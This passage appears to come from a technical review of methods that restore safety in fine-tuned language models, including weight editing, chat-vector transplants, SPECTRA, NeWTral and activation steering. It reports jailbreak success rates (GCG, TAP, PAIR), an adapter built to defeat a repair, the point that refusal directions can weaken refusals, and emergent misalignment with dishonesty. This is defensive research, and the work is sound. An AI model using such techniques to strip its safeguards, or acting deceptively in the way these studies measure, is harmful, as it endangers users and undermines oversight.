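Here $D$ is a set of harmful examples and $X_j$ is the input that weight $w_j$ multiplies. Other researchers developed this score, called Wanda, to make models smaller by deleting unimportant weights, which are those with low scores. Antidote instead sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. A weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 2 scores 1.0, so Antidote would remove it before a weight of 0.8 with inputs of size 1.

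Antidote sets weights to zero, which erases their original values along with the changes from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.80 to 0.83, undoing that change would only require subtracting 0.03. Setting the weight to zero also removes whatever the original model used it for.

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the sentiment task with varying shares of harmful data. On average, Antidote modestly lowered the share of harmful answers, from 73.5% to 60.9%, and reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. It gave no benefit when the training data was clean, which is the ordinary case of safety drift (52.3% harmful answers before, 52.9% after). On GSM8K, accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 21.9% to 16.1%.

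Deleting more weights worsens the trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving accuracy. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, 64.6% of answers were still harmful after 10% of the weights were deleted, and accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.4%. Deleting 25% reduced harmful answers to 57.0%, but accuracy fell to 80.1%.

Another of the team's experiments casts doubt on whether the score identifies weights specific to harmful behaviour. When they computed it from harmless examples, harmful answers averaged 68.5% after the repair, against 67.4% with harmful examples. If the score were specific to harm, the harmless examples should have given much worse results. It seems mostly to find weights that matter for any text, and deleting those may reduce harmful answers partly by damaging the model in general.

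Antidote works about equally well however the fine-tuning was done, which is a practical advantage. Several methods that act before or during training lost much of their effect at high learning rates or over many passes through the data. Antidote still lowered harmful answers on GSM8K from 79.8% to 68.8% at the highest learning rate tested. The repair took about two and a half minutes on one GPU.

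### IRR and Safe Delta: editing the update entry by entry

A more precise option is to reset individual weights to their original values. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), which works this way.

IRR identifies unsafe entries by two criteria. The first is a conflict of sign with a safety vector. If the safety vector would lower a weight and fine-tuning raised it, the two changes oppose each other. This catches the reversals that Safe LoRA's test can't see. The second criterion is importance, measured by Fisher information:

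$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2\right].$$

An entry has a large influence when a small change in that weight would greatly change the probability the model gives to an answer. An entry that conflicts with the safety vector but has little influence can stay, because removing it would bring little benefit.

Removing entries also disturbs the layer's output, so IRR adjusts the ones that remain. The adjustment uses the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that records how errors in different weights add up or cancel. Suppose a layer has two inputs that each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.5, so they tend to rise together. The update adds 0.04 to the first weight and 0.03 to the second. If the first entry has to go, the smallest error in the output comes from raising the second by half of what was lost:

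$$(0.04,\ 0.03) \;\to\; (0,\ 0.03 + 0.5 \times 0.04) = (0,\ 0.05).$$

If the inputs were unrelated, no adjustment would help. The adjustment could also bring back some of the unwanted behaviour if it restores the layer's output too faithfully.

Wu and colleagues tested IRR after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They report that it made models safer against plain harmful requests and jailbreaks while maintaining performance on the intended tasks.

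With all these methods, the owner must decide how much to change, and the right amount depends on the training data. Hsu and colleagues projected all 64 matrices in Llama-2 after training on purely harmful data, but only seven after training on mixed data. They knew what was in the data, but a company that fine-tunes models for its customers may not know. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for such services, where customers' data may be harmful or harmless.

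Safe Delta sets a limit on the estimated loss of safety instead of fixing the number of layers or entries to change. In simplified form, it gives each entry of the update a value $u_j$ for the task and a cost $c_j$ to safety, then chooses which to keep ($m_j = 1$) and which to reset ($m_j = 0$):

$$\max_{m}\ \sum_j m_j u_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j m_j c_j \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose three entries are worth 5, 4 and 3 to the task, keeping them causes safety losses of 1, 4 and 1, and the total loss allowed is 2. The best choice is to keep the first and third and reset the second, even though the second is worth more to the task than the third. A harmless update should cause little safety loss in any entry, so almost all of it would be kept, while a harmful one would lose many entries under the same limit. The method then adds a small correction to the weights to offset the remaining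 safety loss.

In experiments on four datasets, *Safe Delta* reports that its method consistently preserved safety without reducing the benefit of harmless fine-tuning. The results depend on how well the method's estimates of each entry's harm to safety predict real changes in behaviour. If it underestimated the harm from an entry, that entry would stay in the model, however carefully the limit was set.

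### What a finer cut gains and risks

The main argument for finer editing is that it preserves more of the model's performance on the fine-tuned task. In Yi and colleagues' comparison, NLSR scored about twice as high on GSM8K as Safe LoRA. But when Djuhera and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to Llama-3.1, it lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.3 points. They had tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, whereas Yi and colleagues report Safe LoRA at 0.6 for every task. Some of NLSR's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a coarser method not tuned for the task.

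Finer methods also need more information. Safe LoRA requires only published weights, but NLSR and Antidote use example prompts to find the damage. They may miss kinds of harm those prompts don't cover, though the evidence for NLSR is encouraging. In a model fine-tuned on 10% harmful data, NLSR lowered the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a separate benchmark, from 76.1% to 23.3%. It also cut harmful answers by at least two thirds on each of 14 subjects.

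A harder problem is that safety and the task may depend on the same weights. Yi and colleagues found that restoring safety entries in layers 8 to 11 reduced harmful answers the most but also substantially lowered accuracy on news topics. Selecting weights more finely can't help where a single weight serves both purposes, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. A model's owner can at least check a proposed set of weights by editing an equally large random set and comparing the results, as Yi and colleagues did. Another way to check is to switch off the neurons that have been located and measure the effect, as SafeTune, the library by Seth and colleagues, does.

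Targeting the damage more precisely doesn't by itself make a repair effective. Antidote selects single weights and SafeMERGE selects whole matrices, yet in tests by SafeMERGE's developers, SafeMERGE restored far more safety and preserved more of the task performance. SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA use the same formula to find the damage, but on Qwen-2 trained for arithmetic, 8.2% of answers were still harmful after SafeMERGE and 22.3% after Safe LoRA. Much of that gap probably comes from how each method replaces the damaged weights. Safe LoRA can only remove part of the update, while SafeMERGE and NLSR bring in values from a model that is safer than the original.

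## Can lost behaviour be transplanted from another model?

SafeMERGE and NLSR replace damaged weights with values from a safer model, which must be trained first. Another source is the difference in weights between a published chat model and its pretrained version. Safe LoRA uses this difference only as a guide, but adding it to a third model can transplant the behaviour without further training.

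### Chat vectors and instruction residuals

Researchers first used this transplant to teach chat models a new language or recent events. The usual way to do that is continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict raw text such as news articles. But a chat model trained this way gradually stops following instructions. The alternative is to train the pretrained model on the new text and add the chat training afterwards:

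$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{further}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{further}}$ is the pretrained model after its extra training. If a weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.56 in the chat model and 0.47 after training on the new text, the combined model gets $0.47 + 0.06 = 0.53$. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, called the difference between the chat and pretrained weights a chat vector, and Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, called it an instruction residual.

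Jindal and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 3 8B, training on up to a billion tokens of recent news. The table shows the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, and accuracy on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Each cell gives the score after training the chat model directly, followed by the score after the transplant. Before any new training, the chat model scored 35.3% on IFEval and about 75% on GSM8K with either scoring method.

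| New text | IFEval | GSM8K, lenient scoring | GSM8K, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 29.2 / 37.5% | 69.2 / 74.8% | 65.4 / 46.9% |
| 500 million tokens | 26.8 / 36.8% | 68.1 / 73.9% | 59.7 / 55.3% |
| 1 billion tokens | 22.6 / 37.5% | 68.0 / 73.2% | 55.4 / 49.5% |

The transplant restored all of the instruction following and nearly all of the arithmetic. But it did worse than direct training under strict scoring, which also requires the expected answer format. The models could apparently still solve the problems but often wrote the answers in a different format. None of the nine benchmarks tested knowledge of the news, so this experiment doesn't show whether the new knowledge survived.

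Huang and colleagues also measured safety. They trained Llama-2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and also trained some versions on about 80,000 Chinese instructions with answers. GPT-4 rated the quality of each model's replies out of 10, and GPT-3.5 judged whether replies to 200 prompts in each of seven risk categories were unsafe. The last column averages the seven categories.

| Training | Chat quality | Unsafe answers |
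|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions | 6.13 | 21.4% |
| Chat model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions | 6.46 | 7.9% |
| Pretrained model, Chinese text, plus chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1% |
| Pretrained model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4% |

The vector came from a mostly English chat model, yet it reduced unsafe answers in Chinese more than training on 80,000 Chinese instructions did. It also transferred a tendency to answer in English. Without training on the Chinese instructions, the model with the chat vector gave only 62.6% of its answers to the safety prompts in Chinese. For another model, Chinese-LLaMA, the figure was 20.9%.

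Halving the vector fixed the language problem in Chinese-LLaMA, but chat quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe answers to prompts about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the model had already learned from Chinese instructions, half the vector was enough to keep the answers Chinese, safe and useful. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a model trained further on stories. The vector has to be large enough to restore instruction following but small enough to preserve the stories' variety.

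The formula also works in the other order. Since

$$\theta_{\text{further}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{further}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}),$$

adding chat training to the updated pretrained model gives exactly the same weights as adding the new knowledge to the chat model. A method called Shadow-FT uses the second order, and *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) applies it to Portuguese reports on well drilling, with a LoRA adapter trained on the pretrained model and then attached to the chat model. *GIFT* (2026) adds a refinement: while the pretrained model trains, the chat model's confidence in each token determines how much that token counts, which makes the adapter fit the chat model better.

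### Moving chat training to a newer version

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, used the same arithmetic to update models at Meta. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3 from those of its chat version and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1. At 70 billion parameters, the resulting model reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's average performance.

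The remaining gap depends on the donor, the model that supplies the difference, because a transplant can't add training that the donor never had. At 8 billion parameters, the transplanted model scored 28.9% on a hard mathematics test, close to the 27.6% of its donor, the Llama 3 chat model, but far below the official Llama 3.1 chat model's 49.7%.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps new knowledge after the transplant. They trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 on a document it had never seen, added the chat difference, and asked 60 questions about the document. The combined models answered 76.7% correctly, while the ordinary chat models answered none correctly. The larger model lost little of its general ability, but the 8-billion-parameter model's scores fell from 69.5% to 60.4% on a programming test and from 67.9% to 56.5% on a tool-calling test.

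A simple way to predict the outcome of a transplant is to do the same addition and subtraction with benchmark scores. Across more than 500 scores at each model size, these predictions explained over 99% of the variation. Individual predictions can still be far off. For the 8B model on IFEval, the formula gives $32.3 + 66.2 - 40.0 = 58.5\%$, but the actual score was 72.3%. Adding the full difference usually gave the best performance, and scaling the difference up or down changed performance only gradually.

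Neither Cao and colleagues nor Jindal and colleagues measured refusals. The evidence that a whole chat difference restores safety comes mainly from the Chinese experiments.

### Shared ancestry is necessary but not sufficient

Like other task vectors, these differences only fit a model with the same architecture. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025), which moves step-by-step reasoning between models in the same way, also requires the same tokenizer (the scheme that splits text into tokens) and a shared pretraining origin. A small mismatch may be manageable. For a Chinese version of Mistral with a larger vocabulary, Huang and colleagues left out the layers that depend on vocabulary size and added half the vector to the rest.

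Even closely related models can differ too much for a transplant to work. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took five checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. They then added the resulting weight changes from each checkpoint to the others. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after. Adding the weight changes from a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier, instead of fine-tuning it, raised its score to 77.1%, but adding those from a checkpoint midway through the first stage of pretraining lowered it to 17.3%.

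The second stage of pretraining had used different data, and transfers within a stage generally worked better than transfers between stages. The harm was reversible, since fine-tuning the 17.3% model on the mathematics examples raised its score to 78.7%. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) reports a similar limit for averaging, which still worked after long instruction training but could fail after training at the scale of pretraining.

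Model size may matter too. Jindal and colleagues added Qwen 2.5's chat difference to the pretrained Qwen 2 at 1.5 billion parameters, and the average score rose only from 48.1 to 48.5. A similar transfer between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters raised the average from 51.6 to 64.3. But the official Qwen 2 chat model averaged only 49.7, so there was little to gain at the smaller size.

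### SPECTRA: transplanting one direction

A chat vector transplants everything that chat training changed, but the owner of a model with safety drift may want to restore only its refusals. SPECTRA (spectral refusal alignment), which Chhabra and colleagues published in November 2026, transplants only the original model's refusal direction.

Chhabra and colleagues found this direction, $r$, by the method described in the first section. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then chose among them using another 32 of each.

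Next, they run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model. Let $W$ be one of its weight matrices and let the columns of $X$ be the inputs that reach $W$ while the model processes these prompts. The outputs are then the columns of $WX$. Singular value decomposition finds the $\rho$ perpendicular directions that account for most of these outputs. With those directions as the columns of $U$, the projection $\Pi = UU^\top$ filters out the rest of each output. The repaired matrix is

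$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^\top \Pi W,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added term has rank one, because every column of it is a multiple of $r$. SPECTRA edits at most two matrices, the output matrices of the attention part and the MLP in a single layer.

A short proof shows what this does while the model runs. Take any input $x$ and let $h = Wx$ be the output before the repair. Then

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\, r\, r^\top \Pi W x = h + \beta r, \qquad \beta = \alpha\, r^\top \Pi h.$$

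Since $\beta$ is a single number, the edit adds the refusal direction to the output, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. The simplest form of activation steering adds the same amount for every input.

As an example with invented numbers, let $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Suppose harmful prompts mostly produce outputs along the first coordinate, so $\Pi$ keeps that coordinate and sets the second to zero. A harmful prompt that gives $h = (5, 1)$ has $\beta = 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 5 = 0.3$, and the output becomes $(5.18, 1.24)$. A harmless prompt that gives $h = (0.2, 5)$ has $\beta = 0.012$, so its output hardly changes.

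Under this formula, the edit amplifies whatever component the filtered output already has along $r$. If that component is zero, the edit adds nothing, and if it is negative, the edit pushes the model away from refusal.

The filter is also less selective than "low-rank" suggests, since Chhabra and colleagues kept between 51% and 76% of the available directions in the matrices they edited. They chose these directions from harmful prompts alone, so directions that are active on all prompts can also pass through. Even so, the correction at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

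### Compensation for a signal lost earlier

Transplanting the original model's refusal direction worked better than using the fine-tuned model's own when Chhabra and colleagues tested both on a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used a simpler edit without the filter. GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to append to a harmful prompt, succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% with the fine-tuned model's direction and 4% with the original model's.

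The choice of layer also mattered. The layer where the direction is most effective had moved from 14 to 13 during fine-tuning, and inserting the original direction at layer 14 lowered the success rate only to 20%. Inserting the original direction at layer 13 worked best.

They then asked why the fine-tuned model had a weaker refusal signal at this layer. Let $W_1$ and $x_1$ be the original model's matrix and its input, and $W_2$ and $x_2$ those of the fine-tuned model. The lost signal splits into two parts:

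$$r^\top(W_1x_1 - W_2x_2) = \underbrace{r^\top(W_1 - W_2)\,x_2}_{\text{changed weights in this layer}} + \underbrace{r^\top W_1(x_1 - x_2)}_{\text{changed inputs from earlier layers}}.$$

On 200 harmful prompts, the layer added roughly a quarter less along the refusal direction than it had in the original model, and almost none of this loss came from the layer's own weights. Restoring those weights would therefore have done little. SPECTRA strengthens the signal at a later point and leaves the earlier changes in place, so the repair may be less reliable on prompts where the earlier layers produce little signal to amplify.

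### Where SPECTRA helps and where it does not

Chhabra and colleagues applied SPECTRA to five publicly released models, three based on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two on Gemma-2-9B-IT. They tested plain harmful prompts, GCG, manipulation of how the model samples words, and two attacks that automatically rewrite prompts, GPTFuzz and TAP. The last column covers harmful requests specific to the model's field. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent before and after the repair.

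| Model | Plain prompts | Sampling attack | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 / 0 | 18.4 / 9.6 | 31 / 6 | 8.8 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 28.8 / 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 / 0 | 29.6 / 23.2 | 66 / 43 | 15 / 13 | 58 / 0 | 17.0 / 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 / 0 | 29.0 / 29.0 | 62 / 47 | 7.8 / 7.8 | 28 / 0 | 8.5 / 7.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 / 0 | 9.4 / 5.6 | 36 / 0 | 68.6 / 7.0 | 36 / 0 | 20.0 / 5.4 |
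| Gemma-2, finance | 21 / 0 | 49.2 / 16.0 | 66 / 1 | 64.7 / 0 | 8 / 10 | 71.8 / 7.0 |

All three Llama models already refused every plain harmful prompt before the repair, so their general gains are against adversarial prompts. The clearest case of ordinary safety drift is the financial Gemma model, which had answered 21% of plain harmful prompts and 72% of harmful financial requests. SPECTRA reduced these rates to 0% and 7% without any financial safety data.

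The financial Llama improved much less. The sampling attack and GPTFuzz worked exactly as often as before, GCG still succeeded 47% of the time, and harmful financial answers fell by just over a point. TAP became slightly more successful against the financial Gemma. The table compares the repaired models only with the fine-tuned ones, so we can't tell how much of the gain is recovered safety and how much is resistance the originals never had.

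The plain test prompts may also have been too similar to those used to find the refusal direction, because they came from AdvBench, one of the sources for that direction. The researchers tuned the strength and rank for each model, so a new model would need its own tuning and attack tests.

The repair had little effect on specialized skills. Both medical models scored the same on two medical exams before and after the repair, and over-refusal barely changed. The largest drop on a general test was in the financial Gemma's accuracy on yes/no questions, which fell from 91% to 86%. Results on long conversations were mixed, and the models' scores were too low even before the repair to support a firm conclusion. People with access to a model's weights can also use the refusal direction to weaken refusals.

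### Neural Weight Translation: learning the repair from examples

SPECTRA requires the original model, but someone who downloads a LoRA adapter trained on top of a pretrained model has no aligned original to copy from. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, May 2026) addresses this case with Neural Weight Translation (NeWTral), which trains neural networks to convert an unsafe adapter's weights into those of a safer one.

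Arazzi and colleagues trained the translators on pairs of adapters. For each of eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, they collected about ten datasets. They trained one adapter on each dataset alone and a second on the same dataset mixed with safety examples. They used eight pairs per field to train the translators and held out two for testing. The translators learn to turn the first adapter's weights into something close to the second's, without processing any text.

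An adapter contains many matrices of a few different shapes, so each shape has its own translator. The team found that the designs they tried fell into two groups. A cautious translator moved the weights about a quarter of the distance to the safe version and preserved expertise, while an aggressive one moved them further than the whole distance and made the adapters for different fields nearly identical. The final method blends the two for each matrix $A$ in the adapter:

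$$A_{\text{repaired}} = (1-g)\,T_{\text{cautious}}(A) + g\,T_{\text{aggressive}}(A).$$

A small network called a router chooses $g$, between 0 and 1, from the matrix's depth in the model and simple statistics such as its mean and variance. During training, the router tries to keep the blend close to both the cautious output and the known safe matrix. Write $S$ for the cautious output, $D$ for the aggressive output minus $S$, and $A_{\text{safe}}$ for the safe matrix. Minimizing the sum of the two squared distances gives

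$$g^* = \frac{\langle A_{\text{safe}} - S,\ D\rangle}{2\lVert D\rVert^2}.$$

If the aggressive output matched the safe matrix exactly, $g^*$ would be one half, because the router would settle midway between its two targets. In practice, $g$ averaged between 0.18 and 0.30, so the repair relied mostly on the cautious translator. On one model, $g$ had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the correction each matrix needed, although the router has no access to the safe version when it repairs a new adapter.

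### Results on unfamiliar adapters

Arazzi and colleagues tested seven pretrained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows their average results on adapters that weren't used to train the translators. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified answers to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. The last column gives the change in accuracy on questions from the adapter's field.

| Adapter | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
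|---|---|---|
| Trained on field data only | 67.1% | |
| Trained on field and safety data | 3.1% | −2.8 |
| Cautious translator | 27.9% | −0.5 |
| Aggressive translator | 11.4% | −23.0 |
| Blend of the two | 12.2% | −3.7 |

The blend was almost as safe as the aggressive translator and lost far less expertise. Training with safety data from the start was still clearly better, but it requires both kinds of data. A pretrained model has not been trained to refuse, so these adapters had no refusal behaviour to lose. The method gives them new safety behaviour, copied from the general pattern in the training pairs.

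Leaving a whole field out of the translators' training raised the average attack success rate only slightly, by 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points depending on the model, for academic, biomedical and chemistry adapters. Attacks that rewrite the prompt were harder to resist. One of these, an automated attack called PAIR, still succeeded 27.9% of the time after translation, down from 71.8%.

Results were much weaker on 14 adapters that other people had published. Coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and 12 of the 14 adapters improved. Changes for individual adapters ranged from a 47-point fall to a 6-point rise. Of 1,000 answers to harmful prompts, 207 went from harmful to safe and 61 went the other way. One reason for the weaker results is that the translators can handle only the matrix shapes they were built for, which in these experiments meant rank-32 adapters. The method did work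 on a rank-64 adapter after it was converted to rank 32, but Arazzi and colleagues had only one such adapter to test.

They argue that a learned translator is necessary because the change that makes an adapter safe differs from field to field, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.028 between fields. That seems hard to reconcile with RESTA, which used the same safety vector to repair models trained on five different datasets. Part of the explanation may be that separate training runs reach similar behaviour through different weights. Comparing two safe adapters trained on the same data from different random starting points would help settle this.

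The practitioner needs no safety data, but someone else must first train dozens of adapter pairs for each pretrained model. The method can also fail if the adapter's publisher tries to defeat it. In a test where the publisher had access to the translator, a model with a specially altered adapter still answered 85% of harmful questions after translation, compared with 2.5% with the unaltered adapter. An adapter made for a chat model would need a translator trained on pairs for that chat model. Arazzi and colleagues tested only pretrained models, so it is unknown how well the method would repair ordinary safety drift.

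## Can the unwanted behaviour be corrected in the activations while the model runs?

SPECTRA applies its correction to the weights of one layer. Activation steering instead uses a wrapper that intercepts the residual stream at a chosen layer, adds or removes a vector, and passes the result to the next layer.

### Computing a direction and applying it

Steering needs a direction that represents the behaviour. The simplest way to find one, which Chhabra and colleagues used for refusal, is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of text and subtract one average from the other.

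Another option is to run the same prompts through two models. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, compare the fine-tuned model with the original over a set of prompts $P$:

$$c = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\big(h_{\text{ft}}(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\big).$$

They then subtract $\alpha c$ from the fine-tuned model's activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 1$, the average activation at that layer over those prompts returns to its original value. But $c$ includes every change fine-tuning made to the average, so it can mix wanted and unwanted changes, as the weight update does.

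Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average $(4, 5)$ over misaligned answers and $(1, 1)$ over aligned ones. The difference is $v = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the unit vector in that direction is $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting half of $v$ from the activation $h = (4, 2)$ gives

$$h - 0.5\,v = (4, 2) - (1.5, 2) = (2.5,\ 0).$$

Projecting the direction out first measures how far $h$ extends along $r$, then removes exactly that much:

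$$r \cdot h = 0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4, \qquad h - 4r = (4, 2) - (2.4, 3.2) = (1.6,\ -1.2).$$

The difference matters more for an activation such as $(2, -1)$, whose component along $r$ is only 0.4. Subtracting half of $v$ changes that component to −2.1, while projection changes it to zero. Subtracting a fixed vector shifts every activation equally, so a strength that corrects the worst cases may be far too large for the rest. Projection adjusts the shift to each activation, but removing the whole component can be too much. The aligned answers in this example average 1.4 along $r$, so projection overshoots them.

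### What a shift in activations can reproduce

For a single matrix, a weight update and an activation shift are the same thing:

$$(W_{\text{orig}} + \Delta)\,x = W_{\text{orig}}\,x + \Delta x.$$

Subtracting $\Delta x$ from the output would undo the update exactly, but $\Delta x$ depends on the input. With the invented matrices from the first section, $\Delta x$ is $(-0.09, -0.03)$ for the input $(1, 2)$ and zero for $(2, 1)$. A steering vector that cancels the average of these two values would undo half the change for the first input and introduce an error for the second.

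Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend the comparison to the MLP in a transformer layer. In most current models, the MLP computes

$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h),$$

where $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices slightly, the output changes by approximately

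$$\Delta W_d\, m + W_d\Big[\phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h) \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\Big].$$

Shifting the input by $\Delta h$ gives almost the same expression, with $W_g\Delta h$ and $W_u\Delta h$ in place of $\Delta W_g\,h$ and $\Delta W_u\,h$. The only missing term is $\Delta W_d\,m$, so steering before the MLP can't account for changes to its last matrix. Steering after the MLP can, but the MLP supplied only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of each layer's output in the Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured. They therefore steer at the end of the layer, after the outputs of both attention and the MLP have been added to the residual stream.

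*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* tested small trained adapters that shift the activations at every layer, using four models and six benchmarks. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. (The paper's ICML 2026 abstract gives 0.4 to 1.5.) These adapters could vary the shift with the input, but with one fixed vector per layer, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points.

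The equivalence is only first-order, meaning that it ignores effects that grow with the square of the change, and Adila and colleagues warn that it may fail after large updates. Even after small updates, steering at the end of a layer is limited because the layer adds its MLP's output $F(x)$ to the incoming stream $x$, and steering can act only on the sum. For example, if a layer has one activation and $F(x) = \text{relu}(x)$, it outputs 4 for $x = 2$ and −2 for $x = -2$. If fine-tuning halves $F$, the outputs become 3 and −2. To restore the original outputs, steering would have to add 1 to the first or multiply it by 4/3, and leave the second unchanged. No single added constant or multiplier does both, although doubling one weight would restore the original output for every input.

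Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) test the equivalence directly in *First-Order Steering* by converting LoRA updates into steering vectors. They scale each update by a strength $s$, calculate how fast a layer's activations change as $s$ rises from zero, and average that rate over many prompts to get a vector to add at that layer. The straight-line approximation introduces an error whose bound grows with $s^2$, and the averaging introduces another by ignoring differences between prompts.

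One study trained three models of up to 7 billion parameters to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, alone and in combination. The merged LoRA weights produced the intended style 78.2% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the steering vectors. A merging method designed to reduce approximation errors raised the steering vectors' rate to 46.4%, while the best of five other steering methods reached 30.3%. Part of the gap between steering and merged weights arises because the steering was applied at only one layer, while the merged weights changed all of them. The gap was smaller for bullet points (64% with steering and 94% with merged weights) than for analogies (20% and 74%). This may be because adding the same vector each time is enough to change the format of an answer, whereas a good analogy depends on the question.

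### Steering a misaligned model towards honesty

A direction that reproduces only part of a weight update can still be useful for repair. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of repair on emergent misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

The researchers extracted an honesty direction from the original model using 50 scenarios. In each, the prompt describes a mistake the model made in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. Each scenario has two versions, one instructing the model to report truthfully and the other instructing it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each answer and trained a linear classifier to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. The classifier's weights give a direction very close to the difference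 between the average honest and average dishonest activations, and its decision boundary gives a threshold $m$ along that direction.

Their two main methods steer only tokens that fall below the threshold. One moves every such token to the same target value. The other, called mirror steering, moves a token further the lower it is. If $\rho$ is the token's position along the direction, its new position is

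$$\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho) \quad \text{when } \rho < m.$$

With $m = 4$ and $\alpha = 1$, a token at 1 moves to 7, a token at 3.5 moves to 4.5, and a token at 5 stays where it is.

Herbster and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice and steered it with the original model's honesty direction. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure.

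| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Target steering | Mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Mean alignment (higher is better) | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Honesty on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Target steering reversed 41% of the rise in misaligned answers, and mirror steering reversed 49%. Each reversed only 29% of the fall in mean alignment. But they raised honesty by 329% and 281% of the amount lost, respectively, which put it well above its earlier level. A method that returned the model to its earlier state would reverse close to 100% of the change on all three measures.

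The overshoot suggests that steering imposes a level of honesty instead of restoring the old one. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama without the financial fine-tuning, MASK honesty rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering and 75.5% with mirror steering. These scores are within two points of those for the misaligned model, so the final level depended much more on the steering than on the fine-tuning. The steering settings help explain this, since the target for Llama was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers, although the researchers measured the standard deviation over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens.

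The incomplete recovery probably has a different cause. A model that recommends a reckless investment gives bad advice, but it doesn't necessarily contradict anything it says elsewhere. Pushing activations towards honesty may therefore leave much of the damage uncorrected. To correct the rest, an owner would need other directions and a way to find them.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. Their experiment more clearly supports the practical claim that a direction taken from a trusted checkpoint can still work after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues found the same for a refusal direction.

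### Searching for the features that changed

Herbster and colleagues decided in advance to steer towards honesty. A team at OpenAI instead searched for whatever had changed inside its misaligned models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

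$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{with } z_k = 0 \text{ for nearly all } k.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, and $z_k$ is how strongly the feature is active. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that make $z_k$ largest. The method gives a list of candidates without anyone having to propose them beforehand, though some features may not have a clear meaning.

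Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and on insecure code, and all of these made it broadly misaligned. They then narrowed the dictionary down:

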